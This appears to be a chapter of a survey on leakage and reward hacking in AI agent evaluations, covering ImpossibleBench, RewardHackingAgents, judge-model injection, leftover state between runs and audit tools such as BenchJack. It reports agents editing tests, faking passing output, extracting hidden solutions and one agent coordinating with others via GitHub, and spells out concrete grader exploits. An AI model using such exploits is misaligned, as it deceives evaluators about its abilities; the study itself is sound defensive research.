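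Human competitors seem to do little damage by reusing a test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, comparing scores on the public leaderboard, which competitors could consult throughout, with scores on a separate final test. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But those competitors were mostly submitting honest attempts to predict the answers. An agent in an automated loop can make a hundred submissions in minutes, and it may choose them to extract information about the answers.

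The formula does not carry over directly to coding tasks, because random code practically never passes a test. But an agent can use failure messages to fit its code to the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. This raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with visible tests, and from 33% to 38% on versions that agents could pass only by cheating.

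To keep the benefit of feedback, an evaluator can let the agent run one set of tests without limit and use a separate set, without feedback, for the final score. If the agent must see scores from the final set, the evaluator should fix the number of submissions in advance and report it with the result.

### Writing to the grader

An agent can influence its score without touching the grader's code. In SWE-bench, the harness applies the agent's changes inside a container, runs the project's tests and takes the result from their output. Wang and colleagues explain that the harness restores the official test files but leaves other files that the agent has added. Some of those files can change how the test program reports its results, so a failure can appear in the output as a pass even when the tests are correct and unchanged.

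Houlamy and colleagues found variants of this design in several widely used evaluation frameworks. Inspect AI, for example, runs its scorers outside the agent's sandbox, but a scorer that needs to run the agent's code typically does so inside the sandbox, among whatever files and processes the agent left there. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, runs its tests in a separate environment but first applies the agent's changes there, including any files the agent added. The SWE-bench harness has a partial safeguard. Its developers note in the code that an agent's changes can print false passing lines, but the harness rejects those lines only if the test command also ends with an error.

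An auditor should therefore ask where each measurement comes from, as well as who can edit the scoring script.

#### RewardHackingAgents

Some evaluations give the agent access to the scoring code. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the consequences on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of short texts. The agent tries to improve a model by changing the code in its workspace, which also holds the evaluation script and the test data.

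Atinafu and Cohen tested two defences by running the tasks with neither, each alone, and both. The first defence locked the evaluation by computing the score from an untouched copy of the scoring code. The second denied the training script access to the test data. In every run, they logged which files the code opened, checked whether the evaluation script had changed, and compared the score reported in the workspace with a reference score.

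Atinafu and Cohen used three kinds of agent. A scripted attacker tried both to alter the evaluation and to read the test data. A control agent changed nothing. The "natural" agents were small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, which they asked only to improve the score.

| Defence | Scripted attacker alters the score | Scripted attacker reads test data | Natural agents alter the score |
|---|---|---|---|
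| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked evaluation | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence stopped one attack and had no effect on the other, so an auditor who confirms that the scoring code is secure still does not know whether the test data is secure too. The natural agents made no logged attempt to read the test data during training, but the scripted attacker did so every time the rules allowed it.

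The 50% figure, which is the same for both language models, isn't a general rate for language-model agents. It pools two versions of the natural agent, and one may have edited the evaluation script almost every time while the other almost never did. Atinafu and Cohen also count any change to the evaluation script as an attempt to tamper with it, and a small model can make such a change by mistake. The reported scores exceeded the reference scores, so they were wrong whatever the reason for the edits.

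The detectors raised no false alarms on the control, but this is a weak test because the control made no edits, while a real agent makes many legitimate ones. In 11 of 240 undefended control runs, the reported and reference scores differed without any sign of tampering, and Atinafu and Cohen rightly classed these as inconclusive. Locking the evaluation lengthened the natural agents' median running time by 25–31%. In the control runs, using both defences added about 2%.

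#### Judge models

If the grader is a language model, the agent can include instructions to the grader in the work it submits. BenchJack lists this flaw as V4. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "model" that answered every question with the same reply, which contained text designed to confuse the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, this reply had a win rate of 86.5% after the usual correction for length.

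The judge has to read the submission, so an auditor can't close that path. The permission list should specify that the submission may affect the score only through its quality. To test this, the auditor can add a sentence that praises the work or addresses the judge, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the score changes.

Material unrelated to the submission may also influence a judge. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied models that keep notes between conversations. In one experiment, users described how uncritical feedback had harmed them. With its notes from those conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A judge should therefore start each case without notes from earlier ones.

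### ImpossibleBench

A cheating pass is usually hard to distinguish from an honest one. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making honest passes impossible. They took coding tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions.

The "one-off" version changed a single expected value. If a function should return 4 for an input of 2, the altered test requires 5. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added the altered one, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the description, report flawed tests and leave the tests alone. Any pass therefore required a forbidden shortcut, and the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

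GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected output, and others redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting puzzles with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest one. Hiding the tests brought cheating on SWE-bench close to zero but lowered honest performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still write code to fit the tests. Letting agents stop and ask for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but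 had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

#### Newer figures

Liang and colleagues tested newer models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated on 28–30% of them, and Claude Fable 5 cheated on 18%.

The researchers then gave the models their own notes from ten earlier sessions in which updating an outdated test had been correct. Nobody asked the models to cheat, but Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed. A cheating rate measured without memory may therefore be a poor predictor of how often an agent that keeps notes will cheat.

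Some of the altered tests are faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaviour, excluded 66 of the 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 54 of the 348 one-off tasks because the changes had broken the test files. Zhong and colleagues had checked that neither the original fix nor an empty submission passed the altered tests, but a test file that fails to load would also satisfy that check, because no submission can pass it.

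Liang and colleagues counted all 348 conflicting tasks, including 66 faulty ones, so their percentages are uncertain. Without notes, Opus 4.8's pass rate on the other 282 tasks would be between 12% (if it passed all 66 faulty tasks) and 36% (if it passed none). With notes, it would be between 68% and 91%. These ranges don't overlap, so the faulty tasks cannot explain the increase.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Fable 5, the strongest model that Liang and colleagues tested, had the lowest cheating rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute found no clear trend with capability in an evaluation where some models probed the evaluation software for the solution. The institute attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models, which fits these mixed results better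 than a simple link with capability.

These rates show how often an agent uses an open channel when it can't succeed without one. Zhong and colleagues gave agents access to tests that the original benchmark hides and removed every honest way to pass, so the rates don't estimate how many ordinary SWE-bench passes are false.

### Reward in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent is trained to increase its reward, so it has a direct reason to interfere with how the reward is computed. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021) analyse this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Three routes lead from an action to the reward:

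- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → input to the reward function → reward

Suppose a robot arm earns a reward when a camera shows that it has lifted a cup. The intended way to earn the reward is to change the state of the world by lifting the cup. The arm can instead tamper with the reward function, by changing the program so that touching the cup counts as lifting it, or with the function's input, by holding a picture of a lifted cup in front of the camera.

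An auditor can use the diagram to check, for each variable that affects the reward, whether the agent can change it without doing the task. An agent that edits a scoring script changes the reward function, and one that falsifies test output changes that function's input. METR notes that language models, unlike the agent in the diagram, receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It takes their behaviour as evidence of what they learned in training, where such tricks presumably earned reward.

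#### When the agent may see its reward

Reward can also leak an answer without tampering if the agent receives it as an input and adapts to it during the test. Many trained agents do not receive the reward. They choose their actions from observations alone, and the harness computes the reward only for its records.

Showing an agent its reward is legitimate if the reward is part of the task. An agent that has to find which of several slot machines pays best can only do so by trying them and seeing the payouts, which a person in a casino would also see.

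Rewards can leak the answer when a robot has to find a cup by camera and the simulator rewards it at each step according to its distance from the cup. Developers often use such rewards in training because they guide the robot towards the goal. If the robot still receives them at test time, exact distances from three points that do not lie on one line are enough to locate the cup on a table. A robot that remembers its rewards can then find the cup without using the camera, so its score is a poor measure of its vision.

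The auditor should ask whether the agent would still receive the reward in deployment. An agent gambling in a casino would see its winnings, but a robot looking for a cup in a kitchen would not receive a reward that reveals its distance from the cup. The harness should withhold any reward that would be unavailable in deployment. To check whether an agent has relied on the reward, the auditor can substitute rewards from another episode, as with the cup's coordinates, and see whether the robot goes to the wrong place.

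### Leakage or reward hacking?

As with any leak, the channel is part of the evaluation, while reward hacking is something the agent does. Experiments have changed each while keeping the other the same, which is a reason to use separate terms, though many researchers would call everything in this family reward hacking and see no need for a second term.

Thaman gave 13 models the same tasks with the same shortcuts available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one in 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same basic design and initial training as R1-Zero but different later training, did so in 0.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a wider range of cheating rates for newer models in tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Gray Swan defines cheating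 broadly and includes harm such as deleting a file that another team needs.

Thaman also kept the models the same but removed the shortcuts from the environment, which cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative drop of 87.7%) without reducing success on the tasks. Atinafu and Cohen's locked evaluation reduced successful tampering from 50% to zero without any change to the agents.

The agents in Canedo and Chethan's experiment followed error messages that contained the answers. This wasn't hacking, but the comparison was still invalid. METR counted it as reward hacking when o3 wrote code to read the answers to programming problems, even though the environment contained no answers.

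The objection is right that once an agent has rewritten its scorer, the score is worthless whatever we call the problem. But the name affects what people do next. If they see only a badly behaved agent, they may try to train the behaviour away. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses, and suggests fixing the scoring function instead. Even if training improves one model's behaviour, the next model can still tamper with the same scorer.

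The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions during METR's evaluation. METR was trying to estimate its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete about half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that discarding the runs with cheating didn't solve the problem, because it removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

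## Environment side effects: state that outlives the step that made it

When an incomplete reset leaves a fix in the login task's git history, the leaked answer comes from the first agent solving the task, not from the benchmark's designers. Changes that persist this way can link test cases, runs and even evaluations months apart.

### Why runs need to be separate

A benchmark score is usually an average over many runs, each counted as one observation of the agent. This requires that no run change another run's outcome or relevant starting conditions, which *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) calls cross-unit separation. Results can still be correlated when this condition holds. For example, two runs of the same model will often fail on the same hard task without either affecting the other.

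Suppose an agent works through 100 equally hard tasks in one environment. With no leftover files, it has a 40% chance of solving a task. Each success leaves a file, such as a useful script, that raises the chance on the next task to 60%. The file lasts only through that next task, so after a failure the chance is 40%.

1. Let p be the long-run pass rate. A task then follows a success with probability p and a failure with probability 1 − p.
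2. The pass rate must therefore satisfy p = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which simplifies to p = 0.4 + 0.2p.
3. The solution is p = 0.5.

An agent that solves 40% of tasks unaided scores about 50% in the evaluation. The first task starts clean, but over 100 tasks this lowers the expected score only to 49.9%.

Running each task in a fresh environment reveals the fault, because the pass rate drops from about 50% to 40%. Shuffling the tasks does not reveal it. Any task can leave a file and any task can benefit from one, so the expected score is the same in every order. An auditor who tried ten orders would get about 50% each time and might wrongly conclude that nothing was leaking.

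In the records, the agent passes 60% of the tasks that follow a success and 40% of those that follow a failure, which hints that state carries over between tasks. But with 100 tasks, this gap is only about twice its standard error, so it would be easy to dismiss as chance.

Reordering runs helps when only certain runs can affect certain others. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, the first run of each pair could change the second but not vice versa, and swapping their order eliminated the effect.

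Besides distorting the average, the leftover file makes successes come in streaks. The standard error of the score is therefore about 6.1 percentage points, instead of the 5 that an evaluator would calculate for independent tasks. The distortion is worse for pass^k, a measure of reliability used with tau-bench. It is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. With a fresh environment each time, the probability that three attempts all succeed is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If they share the environment, it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 14.4%.

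Leftover state can also lower scores. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every trial, partly because leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several runs fail for the same reason, unrelated to the agent's ability.

### Between test cases in one run

Terminal-Bench's polyglot-c-py task requires a program that works in both Python and C. The tests run the Python side first and then the compiled C side, in the same environment. Houlamy and colleagues found that the Python side can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer, so a submission can pass even if its own C side prints nothing.

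The agent has stopped working by this point, but its code is still running. That code can change what the second test examines without editing the tests. This is also a reward-channel leak, since the grader receives false evidence. Running the C side first would block this trick but might allow the reverse one.

Houlamy and colleagues found the flaw while converting the task for SplitBench, which runs each case in a fresh environment. Their finding is evidence that the path exists, but it doesn't show how often agents use it. They compared SplitBench with seven other grading set-ups and concluded that none of those prevents such interference by design. Even in SplitBench, tests can still affect one another when a case groups tests that the original benchmark runs together.

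Some tests are supposed to depend on each other. For example, one test may create an account that the next one logs in to. Separating them would break the second test, so it makes sense to treat the pair as a single case.

### Between runs

*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones, resets its environments because the agents routinely change files, accounts, settings and caches. It restores a saved virtual machine on Linux, clones a prepared one on macOS, and resets the apps and device state on Android. But restoring a machine does not undo changes to a mailbox or shared folder on someone else's server.

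#### Resets that run too early

The timing of a reset matters too. Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed sequences of tool calls, without a model, so that only the evaluation's own rules could change the result. In each pair of runs, run A sent a service a request to write a value, and run B then began with fresh task files but used the same service. The service carried out A's request after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds.

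In all 150 pairs with a delay, A's value arrived after the harness had set up B and changed B's result from success to failure. In the 50 pairs without a delay, B's setup overwrote A's value, and B's result did not change. The harness had set the correct starting value every time, but a pending operation could overwrite it. The effect disappeared when the two runs stored their values separately, and also when the harness waited for A's operation to finish, restored the service and checked the result before starting B.

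The delay affected A's score as well. All 150 delayed writes counted as failures when the harness scored A immediately, and as successes when it waited for the service to finish. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays, so these counts show how the fault works but not how common it is.

They also reviewed the public documentation of ten benchmarks, including WebArena, SWE-bench and RE-Bench. The documentation clearly described how the environment is reset or deliberately kept for eight benchmarks, but gave clear evidence that runs can be counted separately for only three. WebArena's documentation, for example, covers the restoration of its websites but not of anything stored outside them. The documentation was weakest on unfinished operations, which it did not cover for six benchmarks and covered only partly for two more. The issue did not apply to the other two, because their tools finish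 their work before returning. A single reviewer made these judgements, and the benchmarks may have safeguards that their documentation omits.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tests its restored environments by having a scripted agent continue from five restored copies and from the original live environment. All six runs must end in the same state with the same grade. The script matters because a language model might act differently each time even if the restoration were perfect.

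#### Shared services and parallel runs

Separate containers can share a download cache, a package server or an account with the model provider. Houlamy and colleagues point out that such an account may include file storage, where one run could leave material for another. In the July 2026 security incident at OpenAI, a shared service linked evaluation runs that were supposed to be separate.

Simultaneous runs can interfere with each other even if every reset works, because the resets happen only before and after the runs. For example, if two agents save their answers to the same path in a shared folder, the second answer overwrites the first, and the grader may give both agents the same score.

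Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Avalon-M1* while training teams of up to nine language-model agents. Of their 147 environments, 24 needed repairs because agents collided over shared paths, counters or graders. These agents were teammates on the same task, so the collisions did not make separate runs affect each other. But if a harness ran several independent attempts in one such environment, the same fault would let one attempt affect another.

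### Grader actions in the agent's log

A grader can also leave state behind. To decide whether an agent changed an airline's database correctly, tau-bench resets the data, runs the reference solution, and compares the result with the agent's. The grader uses the same environment as the agent, and that environment lists every action, so the reference actions are added to the agent's list. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* stored this combined list as the agent's actions.

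Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete reference solution. An auditor looking for agents that copied the answer would find a perfect match in those 58 records.

The grader's extra actions are hard to remove by position. They usually come at the end, but in some records the harness added the agent's closing message after grading, which left the reference actions in the middle. Liu's first audit missed 73 episodes for this reason. Comparing the list with the tool calls in the raw model output is more reliable. Among records whose reference solution had at least two ordinary actions, replaying the stored list reproduced the recorded score in 70% of cases. Removing the grader's actions raised this to 92%.

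The maintainers confirmed the fault and added a warning in October 2026, but they did not change the archived records. Anyone who trains a model on those records without cleaning them will train it partly on the reference solutions to test tasks, so the grader's side effect will have contaminated the training data.

#### What regrading did to the scores

Liu traced the general-purpose agent's low score on this benchmark to episodes that the harness had never graded, not to the copied actions. Grading every episode reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among 27 archived runs of that agent and the rival Tool-Calling agent.

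Regrading can introduce new errors because the grader has to rebuild the state in which the agent worked. Liu found such errors in τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. For four files of telephone-support conversations, the regrading program rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so calls to those tools changed nothing and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program issued warnings about individual calls but still printed a final score.

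Correct regrading can also change a ranking. An announced repair to the τ²-bench banking grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. If regrading changes a score, an auditor should therefore find the cause before accepting the new score.

### Traces on the public web

Anthropic also found that earlier agents' searches on BrowseComp had left traces on the web, which later agents came across. An agent can leave these traces without deliberately publishing anything. For example, if a shopping site creates a permanent page for every search phrase, an agent's guesses can become public pages that a search engine will return to the next agent.

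A trace from an agent's work on the test differs from the usual kind of leaked answer. Wang and colleagues, who studied agents answering medical questions, use the term "search-time contamination" for revealing web content that comes from the test set or closely overlaps with it. A trace may contain a promising guess without the question's wording or the benchmark's name, and a filter that looks for those would then miss it.

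Evaluators cannot reset the web, so the traces agents leave there can build up each time someone runs the benchmark. A model tested this year may benefit from last year's searches. Part of its lead over older models could come from the traces those models left, even if each evaluation used fresh containers.

Agents have also left material for one another on purpose. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent posted public messages on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left. Later agents found and used them. Virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems, but all of them could reach GitHub. An analyst should not count the linked runs as separate attempts, even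 though each has its own entry in the results.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning agents often play thousands of episodes, with a reset before each one. Suppose a robot arm has to take a cup from a drawer, and the reset puts the cup back but leaves the drawer open. Every episode after the first success is then easier than it should be. If a success helped only the next episode, the score would be calculated the same way as for the 100 tasks.

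State can also survive inside the agent. Some agents have a memory that summarises what they have observed, and the harness must clear it separately from the simulator. Otherwise, the arm may start an episode with the cup's old position still in memory. To check the simulator's reset, an auditor can run the same seed and actions in a newly started simulator and in one that has already run many episodes. Every observation should match. This test doesn't check the agent's memory, because the actions are fixed. To check both, the auditor can let the agent choose its own actions in each episode, with its random choices fixed.

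Physical robots are harder to reset. A person who puts a cup back by hand may tend to leave it within easy reach, and the gripper may wear down over hundreds of attempts. When comparing robots or policies, evaluators can keep such changes from favouring one of them by recording the starting positions and mixing their trials throughout the day.

#### When state is supposed to persist

Some researchers avoid resets because a robot at work would not have them. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways to evaluate such an agent. One runs the learned policy from a standard set of starting positions, and the other counts the reward the agent collects over its whole lifetime. If the robot pushes a cup into a corner, it has to deal with the consequences, and a reset would remove part of what the lifetime score is meant to measure.

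In a lifetime evaluation, the whole sequence is one observation, even if it contains 10,000 attempts to lift the cup. To measure how much the result varies, an evaluator must repeat the whole lifetime several times. Casheekar and Tangirala apply the same rule to an assistant that keeps information between sessions, counting each continuing stream as one observation.

A benchmark can also test leftover state deliberately. *SWE-Residual* (2026) first has one coding agent attempt a task and declare it finished although its work fails the tests. Another agent then starts from the state the first one left. The benchmark contains 198 such states from 111 tasks. Using leftover state is legitimate here because the benchmark measures recovery from another agent's failed attempt, and every agent under test can start from the same saved state.

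Resetting the environment mid-run also changes what an evaluation measures. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents analyse data over long sessions and build up variables and intermediate results. Clearing the code environment partway through tended to help runs that were going badly, probably because it removed accumulated errors, and to hurt runs that were going well, because they lost useful work. A harness that clears the environment between steps would make it harder to tell how well an agent manages its own state.

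### The two meanings of "side effect"

In AI safety, a side effect usually means unwanted damage that the reward doesn't penalize. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) reduce an agent's reward when its actions make states unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley (2019) built SafeLife, a set of game levels full of patterns that grow and change, to measure how much an agent disturbs patterns unrelated to its goal.

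Some current benchmarks include damaging side effects in the score. To pass an example task in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the agent must mark five unread invoice emails as read and leave every other message unchanged.

Leakage and damage can occur separately. If the agent marks the whole inbox as read, the user can no longer tell which messages are new, so this is a side effect in the safety sense. There is no leakage if the harness restores the inbox before the next run. In the login task, the fix left in the git history damages nothing but gives the next agent the answer.

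Both meanings apply when an unwanted change also reaches another test case or run. If the damaged inbox carries over to a task that involves counting unread messages, the first agent's mistake changes the second agent's result. Both meanings also fit the AISI incident, because GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity had broken its terms of service, and later agents used what an earlier one had left there.

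The remedies differ as well. Penalising damage would not stop an agent from leaving a harmless file that helps the next agent. A complete reset would remove the file, but also the evidence of damage, so the harness should check for damage before resetting.

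## Finding leaks before a run: static methods

Researchers found many of the leaks described so far only after agents had run, and sometimes only after the scores were published. A static check of the evaluation's code, files and settings can find some of these leaks earlier. The method predates agent evaluations and began with notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code in short blocks.

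### Static analysis of notebooks

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers, each row randomly labeled 0 or 1. The code picks the 25 columns that best match the labels before splitting the rows into training and test data. The trained model scores 76% on the test data, but would score about 50% without leakage.

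The fault is that the code selects columns before it splits off the test rows. A random column's correlation with the labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.07. The best 25 columns are the top 0.25%, at least three standard deviations from zero, so their correlations are about 0.21 or stronger. Because the code chose them using all 200 rows, they tend to correlate with the labels in the test rows too.

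The program that Yang and colleagues wrote finds such faults in three steps:

1. It follows each dataset through the code and sorts the operations. Converting units treats each row separately, so it can't carry information from one row to another. Averaging or choosing columns combines rows, so it can. Copying rows is a separate category, because the copies may end up on both sides of the split.
2. It works out which datasets share rows, and which data each model used for training and testing.
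3. It looks for three patterns: training and test data that share rows, training data that contain something computed from test rows, and the lack of any test data that the code uses only once. These correspond to several of Kapoor and Narayanan's L1 types, including preprocessing (L1.2) and selection on test data (L1.3).

Yang and colleagues checked the program against 100 notebooks they had labelled by hand, 94 of which it could process. It reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real, and missed 19. They then ran it on 107,603 public notebooks, at about three seconds each, and it reported leakage in 29.6%. Even among tutorials, the rate was 16.2%. But in their experiments on some of the notebooks, the leaks often changed the accuracy only marginally, so the share of notebooks with a leak is a poor measure of how inflated their results are.

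Later tools made such analysis easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (2025) built it into a popular Python code editor and added suggested repairs. Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended it to notebooks in *LeakageDetector 2.0*, improved the repairs and let developers ask a language model for others. They did not measure detection accuracy again. When a notebook uses its test data too often, the suggested repair is a command that loads new test data, which the developer still has to collect. Running a notebook's blocks in the wrong order can also cause a leak. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) describes a tool that addresses this by linking the data operations in the order they ran.

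### Why agent evaluations need a wider graph

Three of the 19 leaks the program missed involved a model that the notebook saved to or loaded from outside storage. Yang and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately fool the analysis by saving data to a file and reading it back. This gap is occasional in notebooks but would be common in agent evaluations, where nearly everything of interest passes through files.

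The analysis also assumes a complete program. In an agent evaluation, the middle part is missing because nobody knows in advance which commands the agent will run, so a static check has to consider everything the agent can do. In the login task, whether the agent can read the two password tests depends on three things that aren't in the login program's code: which folders the harness places in the container, which user account the agent has, and when the tests arrive.

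The graph has to include files, websites, services, user accounts and the grader, connected by operations such as reading, writing and running. An auditor can examine it with anything from a list of questions to a full analysis of every path.

### Checklists

Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, turned their eight classes of flaw into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. They fall into seven groups:

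| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Does the grading code run outside the agent's container? |
| Input handling | 4 | Does the grader avoid running text from the agent as code? |
| Judge models | 5 | Do clear markers separate the agent's work from the judge's instructions? |
| Scoring | 5 | Do crashed tasks still count in the total? |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Does an agent that submits nothing score zero on every task? |
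| Permissions | 5 | Can the agent reach only the internet hosts that the task needs? |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Has anyone tried to break the whole evaluation? |

Two of these examples, the questions about an empty submission and about breaking the evaluation, are not static, because an auditor has to run something to answer them. The empty submission is still worth running first, since it needs no language model and any score above zero reveals a fault.

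A checklist takes only a reviewer's time, but the answers depend on how well the reviewer knows the evaluation. One item is that developers should keep reference answers out of the agent's file system. The login task's developer could truthfully report that there is no answer file but forget that the git history contains the fix. The list also has no question about what one run leaves for the next, or about how often an agent may see its score. An auditor who relies on the list should add both questions.

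### Pattern rules and file scans

Evaluators can answer some of these questions by using software to search the code. In AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, the grader for database questions runs any answer enclosed in square brackets as Python code. An agent can therefore submit a short program that makes the grader accept every later answer. Python runs text as code with the eval() function, so searching for "eval" finds the flaw in seconds.

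BenchJack includes more than 30 rules of this kind, along with scanners for risky Python code and container settings and a program that maps where the grader's code interacts with the agent's files. According to its instructions, false positives are possible and "false negatives are certain". For example, MLE-bench's grader catches any error during scoring and returns an empty score, which later code does not treat as a failure. A rule can find the line that catches the error, but good programs often contain such lines too, so someone has to follow the empty score through the rest of the code to see the harm.

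File scans search for the answers themselves. Canedo and Chethan wrote a script of this kind after their error messages revealed the fixes. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) also filters test questions as a language model writes them, rejecting any that contain the answer, the identifier of a relevant document or a phrase that hints at the answer. After repeated failures, the software uses a fixed, neutral wording instead.

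Such scans work best for long, distinctive answers, since a search for "42" will match hundreds of harmless files. A plain-text search will also miss compressed or encrypted copies.

### Language-model auditors

A language model can compare parts of a task that a fixed rule cannot. BenchGuard, a tool from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives a model the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and prompts it to find contradictions. In one scientific task, the instructions specified one data file but the reference solution used another, a contradiction that several rounds of human review had missed.

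Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly. Five models together identified 20, for less than $15. They produced 383 findings, including duplicates, so the time people need to read them is a larger burden than the price. Tu and colleagues report that it took them under an hour to sort the 272 findings that didn't match an expert correction.

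Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, reported major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Reviewers checked 56 of the tool's 14,024 major findings and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct.

Most of these problems are faults other than leaks, such as vague instructions, missing software and tests that reject good answers. BenchGuard's success on such faults may not carry over to leakage, because it looks for contradictions between parts of a task, and a leaked answer usually doesn't create one. For example, the instructions can be clear and the grader correct while the right answer is in a folder the agent can open.

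### BenchJack: flaws confirmed by an exploit

Wang and colleagues designed BenchJack to look for ways to cheat. It directs a coding agent, Claude Code in their tests, through three main stages:

1. Reconnaissance. The agent finds the program that starts the evaluation, the scoring code and the definition of every task. It then maps each point where something the evaluated agent controls reaches the grader.
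2. Flaw scan. The agent goes through the eight classes of flaw and marks each as present, absent or uncertain. For every finding it gives the file and line, the tasks affected and a severity rating.
3. Exploit construction. The agent writes a program that gets the highest score it can without solving the tasks, and a second pass checks that the program follows the rules. It must start the evaluation in the official way, leave the benchmark's code alone beforehand, and use only information and actions that would be available to a real agent.

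The last stage runs code, so BenchJack is a hybrid of static and dynamic methods. That stage is also its main strength, because a program that scores 100% without doing any work proves that the benchmark can be exploited, while a suspicious line of code may turn out to be harmless.

Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks and recorded 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, the exploits got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, where they succeeded on all the database tasks but on less than 90% of the whole benchmark. These are the main flaws that the exploits used:

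| Flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment (V1) | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| The agent can reach the answers (V2) | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| The grader runs or parses the agent's input unsafely (V3) | NetArena, AgentBench |
| The grader matches text too loosely (V5) | WebArena |
| The grading logic has gaps (V6) | MLE-bench |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can influence (V7) | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |

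Some of the flaws are simple. In FrontierSWE, a set of hard programming tasks, the agent can write a winning score into the results file before grading starts, and the harness reads that score if the grading script stops early. On many WebArena tasks, an agent can pass by submitting one answer that lists every number from 0 to 999 along with "yes" and "no".

The total of 219 flaws is a poor guide to their severity. Most affect either a single task or the entire benchmark, and one flaw that affects the entire benchmark is enough for a near-perfect score. The exploits confirm only the flaws they use. BenchJack records the remaining findings from the scan as unverified.

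The scores also don't predict what agents will do. BenchJack examined the grading code without time pressure, and its exploits can replace the language model with a script written to cheat. In WebArena, that script also answered the calls meant for the judge model. An agent in a normal evaluation couldn't do this, so the WebArena result probably overstates the danger. The audit is strong evidence that the other benchmarks were open to cheating, but it doesn't show how much of any published score came from cheating.

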